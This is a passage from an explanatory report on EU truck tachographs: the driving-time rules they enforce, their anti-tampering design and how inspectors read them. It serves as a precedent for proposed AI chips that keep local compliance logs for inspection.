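# EU digital tachographs as a precedent for AI chips that keep compliance logs for inspection

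## What is a tachograph, and what is a compliance log on an AI chip?

A tachograph is a recorder that European Union law requires in most heavy trucks and buses. It logs the vehicle's speed and distance, and whether the driver is driving, doing other work, waiting for work, or taking a break or rest. The record stays in the vehicle and on a card the driver carries, and inspectors read it at the roadside or at the transport firm's premises. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have the specialised chips that train and run AI models keep a similar record, so that an inspector could check how the owner had used them. European governments have relied on the tachograph for four decades, despite people who could profit from cheating it, and their experience can help in judging whether the chip version could work.

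### Tired drivers and cheap freight

In *Tachograph*, the European Commission lists driver fatigue, working conditions, road safety and fair competition as the concerns behind the rules the device helps enforce. Fatigue is hard to measure because tired people are poor judges of their own state and employees have reason to hide it. For *Driver Fatigue in European Road Transport*, Vitols and Voss (2021) surveyed 2,861 truck, bus and coach drivers online between May and July 2020. Of the truck drivers, 60% regularly felt tired at the wheel, and 30% said they had nodded off while driving in the past year.

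These figures may be too high, because a union body, the European Transport Workers' Federation, commissioned the study, and an online survey may attract the drivers with most to complain about. The federation's *ETF study on driver fatigue hits the mark* quotes and rejects an objection from the hauliers' association IRU that the study "misses the mark". Vitols and Voss suspect the figures are too low, because drivers told them in interviews that they were afraid to report such incidents. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be worrying for vehicles that can weigh 40 tonnes.

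Much of the harm falls on other people. In 2016, 4,002 people died in European road accidents involving trucks. Car occupants make up about half of the dead in crashes with heavy goods vehicles, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency. Nobody knows how many of these crashes fatigue caused. Vitols and Voss found that estimates vary between studies and that most crash databases probably undercount fatigue-related crashes.

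A truck earns money while it moves, so a firm that lets its drivers exceed the limits on driving hours can charge less than one that doesn't. Vitols and Voss attribute much of the problem to price competition. They also found that low hourly pay pushes drivers to work long hours, and that employers often tell drivers to record working time as breaks or rest. The law treats driving hours as a matter of competition as well as safety because, without some check, firms that obey the rules lose business to firms that break them. Vitols and Voss add that rules become ineffective when the gain from breaking them exceeds the penalty, which they believe happens in road transport.

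### The limits

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) contains the driving and rest limits. Legislators have amended it since, but the main figures still hold, and the European Labour Authority's *Driving light commercial vehicles* (2026) gives drivers the same ones today:

- After four and a half hours of driving, the driver must take a break of at least 45 minutes. The driver may split it into one part of at least 15 minutes and a later part of at least 30.
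- Daily driving may not exceed nine hours, or ten hours on two days of the week.
- Weekly driving may not exceed 56 hours, and driving in any two consecutive weeks may not exceed 90.
- Daily rest must last at least 11 hours. The driver may divide it into three hours and then nine, or cut it to nine hours up to three times between two weekly rests.
- Weekly rest must last at least 45 hours. The driver may sometimes shorten it to no less than 24 and make up the difference later.

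The weekly maximum of 56 hours allows four nine-hour days of driving and two ten-hour days. The fortnightly maximum is less than twice that, so a driver who uses all 56 hours in one week has only 34 left for the next.

An inspector who stops a truck can't tell by looking at the driver whether these rules have been followed. Checking the break rule requires a record of the last few hours, and checking the two-week limit requires a record of at least two weeks, with no gaps in which a driver could hide a trip. In 2006, EU legislators extended the period that roadside checks cover because, they said, experience had shown that nobody could enforce the two-week limit unless checks covered the whole two weeks.

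A driver may exceed the limits to reach a suitable stopping place, if this does not endanger road safety and the driver writes down the reason on arrival. A recorded excess is therefore evidence of a possible offence, and someone still has to decide whether the driver's reason justifies it.

### From the paper disc to the smart tachograph

The tachograph has changed more than the limits it helps enforce. Most of the dates below come from the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, which CORTE (enforcement specialists), ETF (unions), IRU (hauliers) and SQUARIS Consultants prepared for the Commission.

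| Recorder | Mandatory from | How it works, or what it added |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue tachograph | 1986 | Styluses scratch speed, distance and activity into a wax-coated paper disc, which turns once in 24 hours |
| Digital tachograph | 1 May 2006 | Electronic memory in the vehicle and a personal smart card for each driver |
| Smart tachograph, version 1 | 15 June 2019 | Satellite positioning, and a short-range radio link that inspectors can query as the truck passes |
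| Smart tachograph, version 2 | 21 August 2023 | Automatic record of border crossings, location of loading and unloading, and driving-time totals over the radio link |
| Version 2 in vans over 2.5 tonnes | 1 July 2026 | No new functions; extends the duty to vans in international transport |

For heavy vehicles these dates apply to new registrations, and an old recorder would normally stay in use as long as its truck. The EU required earlier replacement in vehicles that work outside their home country, partly because version 2 resists tampering better. Their owners had to replace analogue and early digital tachographs by the end of 2024. Owners of version 1 devices had until August 2025, and Agence Europe reported in *All heavy-duty vehicles registered in EU must be equipped* (2025) that the requirement took effect on 19 August. A haulier who bought a truck for work abroad in 2020, with the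 newest recorder, had to buy another recorder within about five years. Vehicles that never leave their own country are exempt, as Ireland's Road Safety Authority (RSA) tells operators. Several generations therefore remain in service, and inspectors have to be able to read all of them.

Version 2 also reached the market before one of its main security features was ready. It was supposed to verify that its satellite signal came from Galileo, the EU's positioning system, but the service for this was not yet operational in August 2023. The first units went into trucks without this check, on the understanding that a workshop would upgrade them. Newly registered vehicles have had to have the final version only since 24 December 2025, according to *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026), a notice from Eurowag, which sells services to truck fleets.

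Until July 2026, the driving-time rules for goods vehicles began at 3.5 tonnes. From that month they also cover vans between 2.5 and 3.5 tonnes, including those already on the road, when they carry goods across borders or do domestic jobs in a foreign member state. The European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles* says the change responds to the rapid growth of van transport and closes a long-standing gap. A good deal of international freight was travelling just below the weight at which the recording duty started, whether or not firms chose vans to escape the rules.

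### The parties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) governs the tachograph and assigns separate roles to those who handle it. The manufacturer builds the device and must obtain type-approval, an official certificate that the model meets the legal requirements. A workshop approved by a member state then activates the device, calibrates it to the vehicle and inspects it periodically, normally every two years.

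The driver inserts a personal card before setting off. The tachograph records driving automatically once the truck moves, but during a stop it relies on the driver to enter the right activity. It cannot detect whether the driver of a parked truck is asleep in the cab or supervising the unloading. This limits what even a perfectly secure tachograph can prove. Drivers told to log work as rest, an instruction Vitols and Voss often heard about, can do so without tampering with the device.

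The transport firm may be a large company or one person with one truck. It must plan work so that drivers can keep to the limits, check that they do, copy the data from the vehicle and the cards, and keep the copies for at least 12 months. It may not pay drivers by distance or by the amount of goods carried if that would endanger road safety or encourage infringements. Under the European Union's 2006 regulation, the firm is liable for its drivers' infringements, including those committed in another country, but member states may consider evidence that it could not reasonably have prevented them. The firm's customers also have some responsibility, because the delivery schedules in their contracts must respect the limits.

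The inspector works for a national control authority and has the right to access the data at any time. Each of these users except the manufacturer has a different type of smart card, which determines what the holder can read or change.

The rules exist partly to protect drivers, but the record can also be used to convict them. The firm stands to gain most from a false record, and it has the truck and the recorder inside it almost all of the time, while an inspector may have them for half an hour.

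### A compliance log on an AI chip

AI developers train and run their largest models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. A compliance log would record how such a chip was used, so that someone could later check whether its owner had followed a rule. The log would be stored on the chip or on hardware attached to it. The rule might cap the computation used to train a single model, or it might be an export licence condition restricting who may use the chip. To help enforce a computation cap, the log would have to show how much computing the chip did, when, and probably together with which other chips. Like the hours and kilometres recorded by a tachograph, these data measure activity but by themselves reveal little about its purpose.

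People discussing AI governance easily confuse a compliance log with two other ways of checking on chips.

Under routine reporting, usage records go to an authority on a schedule or continuously, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took this approach by requiring developers to report training runs above a certain amount of computation, though the reports came from developers rather than chips. A truck under a similar system would transmit its driving hours to a ministry every night. The authority gets its own copy before the owner has much reason to alter the original, but it also collects a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong.

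A local log stays on the device until an authorised inspector asks for it, and nobody will ever read most of it. Compared with continuous reporting, the owner gives up less privacy and fewer commercial secrets, and the authority does not need a system to receive a constant stream of data. The drawback is that the party under scrutiny holds the evidence between inspections.

A chip can also enforce a rule directly and keep no readable record. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, describes an "operating license" under which the chip works only while it holds a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. Heavy trucks in the EU already have a similar device, the speed limiter, which enforces a maximum speed without anyone having to read a record. Direct enforcement suits a rule without exceptions. A truck that shut itself down after four and a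 half hours of driving might do so in the fast lane of a motorway, whereas the actual rules let the driver continue to a safe place and explain later. Direct enforcement also leaves no log for an inspector to check if an owner gets around it.

The tachograph is mainly a system for inspection on demand. The vehicle unit, its main box in the cab, and the driver card both store data, but neither sends anything to an authority on a schedule. The smart tachograph's radio link opens only when an inspector's equipment requests it. It then sends a short list of data relevant to possible tampering or excess driving, which the inspector must delete within three hours unless the data point to manipulation or misuse. The device warns a driver who is about to exceed the permitted continuous driving time, but it does not stop the truck. The exception to inspection on demand is that firms must copy the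 data regularly, though they keep the copies in their own archives and an inspector still has to ask for them.

In the long run, CNAS wants chips that resist tampering so well that physical inspections become less necessary. As a nearer step, it proposes tamper-evident chips, on which interference would leave traces that cannot be removed, and it suggests that these could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. The tachograph relies on much the same assumption. The comparison should help to show whether a record held by someone with a motive to falsify it can be good enough evidence for an authority that checks it only occasionally, and how much hardware, certification and inspection that requires.

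## How does a smart tachograph protect its record?

The record of a truck's day starts as electrical pulses at the gearbox and becomes a signed computer file when the firm or an inspector wants a copy. In between, the data pass along a cable and through a processor, a clock, a memory and a driver card, and someone can try to falsify the record at any of these points. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets more than 400 numbered requirements for version 1 of the smart tachograph, many of which aim to prevent tampering or make it visible. Version 2 kept the basic design.

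### From the gearbox to the vehicle unit

The motion sensor usually sits in the gearbox housing, where it produces a pulse each time a tooth of a turning gear passes. The vehicle unit converts these pulses into speed and distance using the number of pulses the truck produces per kilometre, which depends on the gearing and the tyres. A workshop measures this number and stores it in the vehicle unit during calibration. In a truck that produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre, 178 pulses a second mean 80 km/h. If the workshop entered 10,000 instead, the tachograph would show 64 km/h and every recorded distance would be a fifth too short.

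Even without tampering, a tachograph's distance record is approximate. The rules allow an error of 4% in normal use, so a 600 km trip may be recorded as anything from 576 to 624 km. Detecting movement is easier than measuring distance. The vehicle unit treats the truck as moving once the sensor delivers more than one pulse a second for five seconds. At 8,000 pulses per kilometre, that threshold is a speed of less than half a kilometre per hour.

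A cheat could cut the cable between the sensor and the vehicle unit or feed other pulses into it. To protect the link, a workshop first pairs the two devices. Each vehicle unit holds one half of a secret master key, and each workshop card holds the other half. When the card is inserted, the vehicle unit combines the halves to unlock the sensor's own key, then sets up a new key with the sensor for later communication. The sensor sends its pulses in real time and also keeps its own count of them, which it sends in encrypted form when the vehicle unit requests it. If someone adds or removes pulses along the cable, the sensor's count will differ from the vehicle unit's.

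Pairing also leaves a record. The vehicle unit stores the serial numbers of the sensors in its 20 most recent pairings, and the sensor stores the first and latest vehicle units it was paired with. If someone swaps in a sensor from another truck, both devices will therefore have a record of it.

The encrypted link does not protect the record if the sensor produces the wrong number of pulses, as it did when drivers put magnets on it. Smart tachographs must therefore compare the sensor's data with movement calculated from satellite positions. Manufacturers may add other independent sources of movement data.

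### The clock, the memory and the driver card

Because the rules limit driving time, falsifying the clock would help a cheat as much as falsifying the speed. The vehicle unit stores all times in UTC, the world's reference time, which avoids confusion when a truck changes time zone or the clocks go forward. The driver can shift the displayed time in half-hour steps, but this doesn't change the record. The clock may drift by at most two seconds a day under test conditions, and the unit resets it from satellite time every 12 hours. If the clock and satellite time differ by more than a minute, the unit corrects the clock and logs the discrepancy.

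When the truck stops, the vehicle unit switches the driver's activity from driving to other work until the driver selects something else. If the driver selects break within two minutes of stopping, the unit records the break as starting when the truck stopped. The unit records activity by the minute and counts a minute between two minutes of driving as driving, so a short wait at a traffic light doesn't interrupt the driving time.

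Article 4 of the EU's 2014 regulation requires digital tachographs to record distance, speed, time, certain vehicle positions, the driver's identity and activity, events and faults, and details of inspections, calibrations and repairs, including which workshop did them. The vehicle unit and the driver card store different parts of this data for different periods.

| Data | Vehicle unit | Driver card |
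|---|---|---|
| Driver's activities | 365 days, for everyone who drove the truck | 28 days, or 56 on cards made for version 2, for every truck the driver used |
| Distance | Odometer reading at each midnight, 365 days | Total for each day |
| Speed, second by second | Last 24 hours of movement | None |
| Positions | 365 days | Yes, for the driver's own trips |
| Calibrations | The first one and the 20 most recent | None |
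| Inspections | The 20 most recent | The most recent |

In both places, new data overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. The 365-day figure assumes an average of 256 changes of activity a day, so a truck with fewer changes may hold much more than a year of records. The card's capacity had to grow because inspectors may now look back further. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, the period covered by roadside checks rose from 28 to 56 days on 31 December 2024.

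The firm has one copy of the record in its truck and the driver has another on the card, so someone who wanted to remove an hour of driving afterwards would have to change both. The copies also link the histories of different trucks. When a driver changes trucks, the second vehicle unit reads the first truck's registration number from the card, along with the time the driver took the card out, and stores both. Odometer readings show when a truck was driven without a card. If one driver removes a card at 412,900 km and the next inserts one at 413,050 km, somebody drove 150 km in between without one.

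Keeping one copy on the driver's card and another in the vehicle unit protects the record against later changes, but it doesn't provide a second measurement. The vehicle unit writes both copies from the same pulses, so if the pulses are wrong, both copies are wrong in the same way. When drivers enter by hand what they did away from the truck, such as a night's rest, only the card stores those activities. The vehicle unit records only that the driver made a manual entry.

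### Keys, certificates and the signed download

A download copies data from the vehicle unit or a card, together with a digital signature, and leaves the original in place. The signature depends on two mathematically linked numbers called keys. The vehicle unit keeps its private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the file is unchanged. If a haulier edits the downloaded file to show 20 minutes of driving as rest, the check fails.

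An inspector must also be sure that the public key belongs to a genuine vehicle unit, since a forger could create a pair of keys on a laptop. The proof is a certificate, a short signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular device. Tachograph certificates form a chain. A European root authority, run by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, signs a certificate for an authority in each participating country, and the national authorities sign certificates for vehicle units and cards. The inspector's software needs only the root's public key in advance. It uses that key to check the national certificate, the national certificate to check the vehicle unit's, and the vehicle unit's to check the file. A Portuguese inspector can therefore verify a file from a Polish truck without going online or contacting the Polish authority.

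Cards and vehicle units also use certificates to identify each other. When a driver inserts a card, each side sends its certificate and answers a random challenge, which it can do only with the right private key. Copying a card's readable contents onto a blank one therefore does not produce a working duplicate. The vehicle unit locks a genuine card in the slot and releases it only after the truck has stopped and the card has received its data.

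The motion sensor has no certificate and depends on the shared master key described above. The European Commission's data dictionary allows up to three versions of the workshop card's pairing key, so that a workshop can handle devices of different ages. Shared keys suit a simple component, but losing one does more damage. A thief who obtained both halves of a master key could imitate motion sensors all over Europe, while one who extracted a single vehicle unit's private key could forge only that unit's files.

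Certificates also expire. A vehicle unit may operate normally for 15 years from the date its certificates take effect, then allows only downloads for three more months. This limits how long a device can stay in use while methods of attack improve.

### Four cards and numbered seals

The four types of card differ in colour and in what they let the holder do:

- The white driver card identifies the driver and receives a copy of the driver's activities. With it, a driver can view and print the record and download the card, but not the vehicle unit's memory.
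- The yellow company card lets a transport firm download the vehicle unit. The firm can also lock its data, so that another company that later buys or rents the truck cannot read them.
- The blue control card gives an inspector access to all the data, whichever company has locked them. It also opens a function for checking the calibration at the roadside.
- The red workshop card opens calibration. Its holder can activate the tachograph, pair sensors, set the clock and odometer, and enter the number of pulses per kilometre.

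None of these cards lets its holder edit or delete past activities. The workshop card is still the most dangerous if misused, because it can change how the tachograph measures everything afterwards. For each calibration, the vehicle unit stores the workshop's name and card number, along with the old and new clock and odometer values. When an inspector checks the tachograph, the vehicle unit logs the control card's number, and the card stores its own record of the check, with room for at least 230 such records. The driver and the inspector therefore both have a record if they later disagree about whether a check took place.

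Physical seals reveal tampering that cryptography can't detect, such as unscrewing the sensor from the gearbox and leaving it hanging motionless but still paired. The rules require a seal on every connection that someone could otherwise open to change or lose data without detection. The main example is the joint between the sensor and the gearbox. Each seal has a unique number that also appears on a plaque in the cab and, after calibration, in the vehicle unit's memory, so replacing a broken seal with another from the same manufacturer leaves a mismatch.

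A broken seal does not prove fraud, because a mechanic may break one in an emergency or to fit or repair a speed limiter. The mechanic must then explain the reason in writing. After work on a speed limiter or other safety device, an approved workshop must reseal the connection immediately.

### Events and faults

The tachograph classes an abnormal operation as an "event" if it may result from attempted fraud and as a "fault" if it may come from a malfunction. In both cases, it warns the driver and records the irregularity in memory. The events below matter most for detecting manipulation, though each can also have an innocent cause.

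| Event | What triggers it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Motion data error | Data from the motion sensor stop arriving normally or fail a check of origin or integrity | Damaged cable |
| Vehicle motion conflict | Movement calculated from satellite positions contradicts the motion sensor | Satellite signals reflected by tall buildings |
| Power supply interruption | The sensor or vehicle unit loses power for more than a fifth of a second, except when the engine starts | Battery replacement |
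| Driving without an appropriate card | The truck drives without a suitable valid card in the driver's slot | Lost or stolen card |
| Security breach attempt | Something else affects the security of the sensor, vehicle unit or separate satellite receiver, such as an opened case | Failing electronics |
| Satellite-signal anomaly, version 2 only | The receiver detects an attack, or the signal fails authentication | Radio interference |

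Some deliberate tampering is recorded as a fault, the category for malfunctions, rather than as an event. A motion sensor must either be immune to magnets or react to them, and if it reacts, the vehicle unit records a sensor fault. An inspector who reads only the events would therefore miss a magnet placed on the gearbox to commit fraud.

The driver can also stop the vehicle unit from logging some events by declaring special conditions. If the driver declares a ferry or train crossing, the unit logs no motion conflict, because satellite positioning then shows movement that the gearbox sensor does not. If the driver declares that the trip falls outside the driving-time rules, the unit logs neither motion conflicts nor driving without a card. These declarations stay in memory for 365 days, so an inspector can question one that looks false, such as a ferry crossing declared 300 km from the sea.

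The vehicle unit has limited memory for events. For power interruptions, motion errors, motion conflicts and driving without a card, it keeps the longest event on each of the last ten days on which one occurred, as well as the five longest of the past year. Keeping the longest events prevents a cheat from pushing a three-hour power interruption out of memory by causing fifty brief ones. The unit also counts similar events on the same day, up to 255. For security breach attempts, it keeps the ten most recent of each type.

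### Checking the satellite signal

A smart tachograph uses satellite signals to record its position, set its clock and check whether the truck is moving, which creates an incentive to forge those signals. Ordinary civilian signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a small transmitter in the cab could make the receiver show the truck as parked, matching a motion sensor that someone has disabled.

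Galileo now offers a check called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA. A satellite sends its navigation data with a short code calculated with a secret key, and discloses the key later. The receiver keeps the data and the code until the key arrives, then tests whether they match. A forger can't produce a valid code until the key is public, and by then the receiver no longer accepts new messages that use it. Version 2 tachographs record whether the position at each border crossing passed this test.

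OSNMA was missing when version 2 reached the market. The European Commission (2025) dates the first design and proof of concept to 2013. Satellites began sending the data in test mode in 2021, but the European Commission acknowledged that it came without formal guarantees. According to ESPORG, an association for secure truck parking, the European Union's transitional rules allowed new vehicles to have tachographs without working OSNMA until 31 May 2024 or five months after the service's official start, whichever came later.

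Galileo OSNMA started on 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency. The exemption therefore ended that December, 28 months after version 2 became mandatory. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* describes the tachograph as the first application designed to benefit from the service. Tachograph manufacturers could do little about the delay because the missing part was in a satellite programme they did not run.

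OSNMA authenticates the content of Galileo's messages but not the signals' arrival times, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), a paper on simulating Galileo signals, explains that an attacker can manipulate the timing while leaving the messages valid. The receiver then calculates a false position from genuine messages, so EUSPA goes too far in calling the position data "tamper-proof". This attack is harder than inventing a signal from nothing, and Galileo is developing a further service that authenticates part of the signal itself.

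The new checks have also caused trouble for drivers who did nothing wrong. Trans.INFO, a transport news site, reports that Italian authorities have penalised drivers over missing satellite signals under a rule meant for manipulated or broken tachographs. The fines run from €866 to €3,464, and drivers can lose their licence for up to three months. Officers treated the error codes as proof of a violation, even though Italy's interior ministry had told them in February 2024 that the two codes concerned, !0F and !1C, point to a software anomaly or a temporary authentication problem.

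### One truck's day

The day in this example is invented, but it follows the rules for version 2. A driver takes a load from Belgium to Germany in a truck that produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre and averages 75 km/h on the road. The card has been out of the slot since 17:00 the day before. Times are in UTC.

| Time | What happens | Odometer (km) | New entry in the vehicle unit and on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
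| 05:00 | Driver inserts the card and checks the truck | 412,300 | Start of working day, position, other work |
| 05:15 | Truck leaves the depot | 412,300 | Driving |
| 05:55 | Truck's total driving time reaches a multiple of three hours | 412,350 | Position |
| 06:51 | Truck enters Germany | 412,420 | Both countries, position |
| 08:55 | Three more hours of driving completed | 412,575 | Position |
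| 09:15 | Truck stops and driver selects break | 412,600 | Break |
| 10:00 | Truck sets off again | 412,600 | Driving |
| 12:00 | Driver reports unloading through the menu | 412,750 | Unloading, position, other work |
| 13:00 | Empty truck sets off | 412,750 | Driving |
| 13:40 | Three more hours of driving completed | 412,800 | Position |
| 15:00 | Truck parks | 412,900 | Other work |
| 15:10 | Driver takes out the card | 412,900 | End of working day, position |

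The day is legal because the driver drove for eight hours in total and never for more than four without a 45-minute break. The hour of unloading doesn't count as a break. The three-hour positions are recorded at odd times because the counter is tied to the truck, not the driver's day, and has been running since a workshop activated the tachograph. In this example, the counter was two hours and 20 minutes past the last multiple of three hours when the truck left the depot.

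The motion sensor has produced 4.8 million pulses, but it keeps no history of the trip. Its permanent memory holds its identity and its pairings. The vehicle unit holds the entries in the table, the driver's name and card number, and 28,800 speed readings, one for each second of driving. Those readings will disappear after another 24 hours of movement. At midnight the vehicle unit adds the odometer reading of 412,900 km. The driver card holds the day's total of 600 km and the truck's registration number. Only the card holds the 12 hours of rest before 05:00, which the driver entered by hand.

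If the firm downloads the vehicle unit's data that evening, it gets a signed copy of the day's record. The original stays in the truck for about a year, so deleting the office copy hides little from an inspector who can still reach the truck.

Now suppose the driver unplugs the motion sensor at 13:00 and drives the last 150 km without it. The vehicle unit receives no pulses, so it doesn't record the two hours of driving. The odometer stays at 412,750 km and the activity stays at "other work". The unit logs a motion data error lasting two hours and, because the sensor has lost power, a power interruption. It also logs a motion conflict, because the satellite receiver shows the truck moving at 75 km/h. An inspector can find these three events in the record, along with an end-of-day position 150 km from the place of unloading with no distance recorded between them, and a broken seal on the sensor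 connection.

### Valid signatures on false values

Subtler interference might leave none of these traces. If a device makes the sensor itself count only half the pulses and also deceives the satellite receiver, the vehicle unit will calculate a false distance, store it in both places and sign it correctly. The signature proves which vehicle unit recorded the distance and that nobody has altered it since, but no key or certificate can prove that the distance was true when the unit recorded it.

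A signature cannot correct a false entry, such as an hour of unloading that the driver logged as a break. A valid driver card proves that the card was in the slot, but someone else could have been driving. In both cases the file would pass every cryptographic check, and an inspector would need evidence from outside the tachograph, such as a timestamped delivery note or a comparison of the driver's face with the photo on the card.

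## How do inspectors read the record?

An inspector can read the tachograph's record by radio as the truck passes, with a control card once the truck has stopped, or from the copies in the transport firm's archive. The radio query yields at most 25 items of data and takes seconds. An inspection of the firm can cover a year of records for every truck and driver, but it takes far longer, so inspectors need a way to choose which trucks and firms to inspect.

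### The radio query

A smart tachograph has a short-range radio antenna near the middle of the windscreen. The inspector points a reader at it from the roadside or from a patrol car in the same traffic. The vehicle unit refreshes the data for transmission every 60 seconds and encrypts them. The inspector needs a new-generation control card to decrypt them. The European Commission's technical rules exclude the driver's identity from the transmission.

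Version 1 sends 19 items and version 2 adds six. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants list them all in their guidance for inspectors, and the table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Items | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Truck and time | Registration number, time of the data | Text, time |
| Cards | Driving without a valid card, valid driver card present, card inserted while driving, second driver card present, last session closed | Yes or no |
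| Current driving | Current activity, current speed | Yes or no, km/h |
| Speeding | Speeding event | Yes or no |
| Possible tampering | Motion data error, vehicle motion conflict, power interruptions, sensor fault, latest security breach attempt | Yes or no for the first two, then a count, a code and a time |
| Clock and calibration | Latest clock adjustment, latest calibration, the one before it, first calibration in this truck | Stored values |
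| Version 2 only | Latest authenticated position, continuous driving time, longest daily driving time in the current and previous shift, longest daily driving time this week, weekly total, fortnightly total | Times |

Nine of the first 19 items are yes-or-no flags that cover only the past ten days. A flag doesn't show how long an event lasted, so a damaged cable that failed for a minute and a sensor that someone unplugged all night both appear as "true".

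In the hypothetical example above, a driver unplugged the truck's motion sensor for the last 150 km of the day. The next morning, with the sensor reconnected, the truck passes a German patrol car. The patrol's reader shows "true" for motion data error and motion conflict, and at least one power interruption. The driving-time values look fine because the vehicle unit calculates them from the pulses it received, so they show six hours for the previous shift although the driver drove for eight. The extra data in version 2 therefore help inspectors find drivers who exceed the limits without falsifying the record, but inspectors still need the tampering data to find those who falsify it.

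If nobody queries the truck for ten days, both flags return to "false". The vehicle unit may still hold the two-hour event, but an inspector would find it only after stopping the truck for some other reason.

Inspectors use the query only to select trucks for a closer check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) forbids automatic fines or penalties based on it, so an inspector must first stop the truck and confirm the suspicion. This limit is sensible because every flag for possible tampering can also have an innocent cause. The regulation also lets inspectors continue random checks regardless of the radio data.

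Some trucks send no signal. A truck from before June 2019 that works only in its own country may still have a tachograph without the radio link. In a newer truck, the driver may have covered the antenna, which is an offence in itself. A metal badge or a strip of reflective foil on the windscreen can also block the signal. A missing signal is more suspicious in a truck from another member state, because it should have had a version 2 tachograph since August 2025.

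### Who has the readers?

New trucks had the radio link from June 2019, but member states did not have to buy devices that could read it until August 2024. Even then, the law required them to equip their inspectors only "to an appropriate extent", without giving a number. *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the centre ordered a prototype from the manufacturer Q-FREE and showed it to visitors in May 2016.

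Dutch inspectors had readers as early as August 2021, and Polish inspectors had them from that November. When the deadline arrived, the Hungarian police and the Lithuanian inspectorate still had none, and Finland had about one per control station, according to trans.iNFO's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024). Hungary's road transport inspectors acquired 45 antennas that December, according to *TachoScan Control strengthens presence across Europe* by Eurowag, which sells the software used with them. Spain's transport ministry gave the Civil Guard 30 readers in October 2024. Some member states had still not complied long after the deadline, according to trans.iNFO's *80 trucks checked in 20 minutes. Southern European services test new equipment*, which does not name them. The law doesn't specify how many readers a country needs, so it is hard to say whether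 30 are enough for one the size of Spain.

The same article describes a demonstration on the A1 motorway between Florence and Bologna, where the Italian traffic police screened up to 80 trucks in 20 minutes, or one every 15 seconds. Journalists were watching, and the result is better evidence of how fast the equipment reads than of how well it finds offenders.

Germany has published the largest figures. Its Federal Office for Logistics and Mobility, BALM, made 750,000 remote checks in 2023 and a million between January and October 2024, according to trans.iNFO (2025). BALM's business report, *2025 Geschäftsbericht* (2025), gives more than 1.25 million checks for the whole of 2024, or about 3,400 a day, excluding toll checks. These figures include more than tachograph queries, because BALM's patrol vehicles also measure the dimensions of passing trucks.

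Poland has begun installing permanent readers. It opened its first fixed station in March 2026 at Wola Dębińska, on national road 94. A second followed on the S7 expressway between Kraków and Warsaw, with readers covering both carriageways, according to Interia Motoryzacja's *Nowa pułapka na kierowców ciężarówek. Zdalna kontrola działa na trasie S7*. The station checks trucks automatically and alerts inspectors, who choose which ones to stop. A fixed station can read every equipped truck that passes, day and night, but drivers soon learn where it is.

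All these figures count trucks queried. Judging the method also requires a hit rate, the share of selected trucks in which inspectors then find an offence, and no authority seems to have published one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 passing trucks have manipulated tachographs, and that the radio data flag 18 of them and about 5% of the others. Inspectors would stop 67 trucks, of which 18, or 27%, would have manipulated tachographs, compared with 2% of trucks stopped at random. But most of the stopped drivers would be innocent, and two trucks with manipulated tachographs would not be stopped.

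BALM says its inspectors now stop vehicles only on concrete suspicion, which spares honest drivers a delay. An Italian good-practice sheet published by the European Labour Authority (2025) suggests that remote reading could turn compliance into a competitive advantage. But a firm whose manipulation raises no flag gets the same advantage, because its trucks appear compliant in the radio data. If inspectors gave up random stops altogether, the most skilful cheats would face fewer checks than they did before the radio link existed.

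### The roadside check

Once the truck has stopped, the driver must hand over the driver card and any printouts or handwritten records. The inspector puts a control card into the vehicle unit, which gives access to the whole memory. The law allows the inspector to check driving times from the display, a printout or a download. The display is quick, and a printout from the tachograph's own printer is enough for a question about a single day. For a longer period, a download is more practical because software can add up the hours and look for missing breaks. Unlike a printout, a download also carries the digital signature.

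In the invented case, the software detects no problem with the hours, because the record shows four hours of driving, a 45-minute break, two more hours of driving and then more than three hours of other work. Only the events and the recorded positions show that a trip is missing, so the inspector has to check those as well.

Next the inspector looks at the seals, checking their numbers as well as whether they are intact. A properly trained inspector may also break a seal to examine what is behind it, under a strict procedure:

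- The control card must stay in the tachograph from the moment the inspector removes the seal until the inspection ends, so that the vehicle unit has a record of the inspector's presence.
- The inspector must give a written statement with the date and time, the vehicle identification number, the inspector's name and authority, the control card number and the number of the old seal.
- An inspector with sealing equipment may fit a new seal, whose number goes into the statement. Otherwise an approved workshop must do so within seven days.

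Without paperwork showing that an inspector broke the seal, the next inspector to stop the truck might think the driver broke it. A dishonest driver could also falsely blame damage on an earlier inspection.

Gearbox sensors are hard to test at the roadside, so Article 38 of the EU regulation lets inspectors send a truck to an authorised workshop if they have found enough evidence for a reasonable suspicion of fraud. The workshop checks whether the tachograph works, stores data correctly and has the right calibration values. Inspectors can also ask it to search for manipulation devices. If the workshop finds one, the authorities may remove the device, the vehicle unit or its parts, and the driver card, and use them as evidence under national rules.

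A firm can lose hours of work when an inspector refers its vehicle to a workshop, so there is good reason to require some evidence of tampering first. But the inspector must find that evidence with a laptop and a torch, often within half an hour, and a well-hidden device may leave too little evidence to justify the workshop test that would expose it.

In the invented case, the workshop might find nothing, because it tests the tachograph as it is on the day and the driver had already plugged the sensor back in. The log would still show what happened earlier, so the case would depend on the three events, the gap between the positions, and the broken seal. The workshop test would be more useful than the log for finding a device that stays in place permanently and stops the tachograph from logging events.

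### Why 56 days?

Since the end of 2024, roadside checks have reached back 56 days instead of 28, under rules that the European Union amended in 2020.

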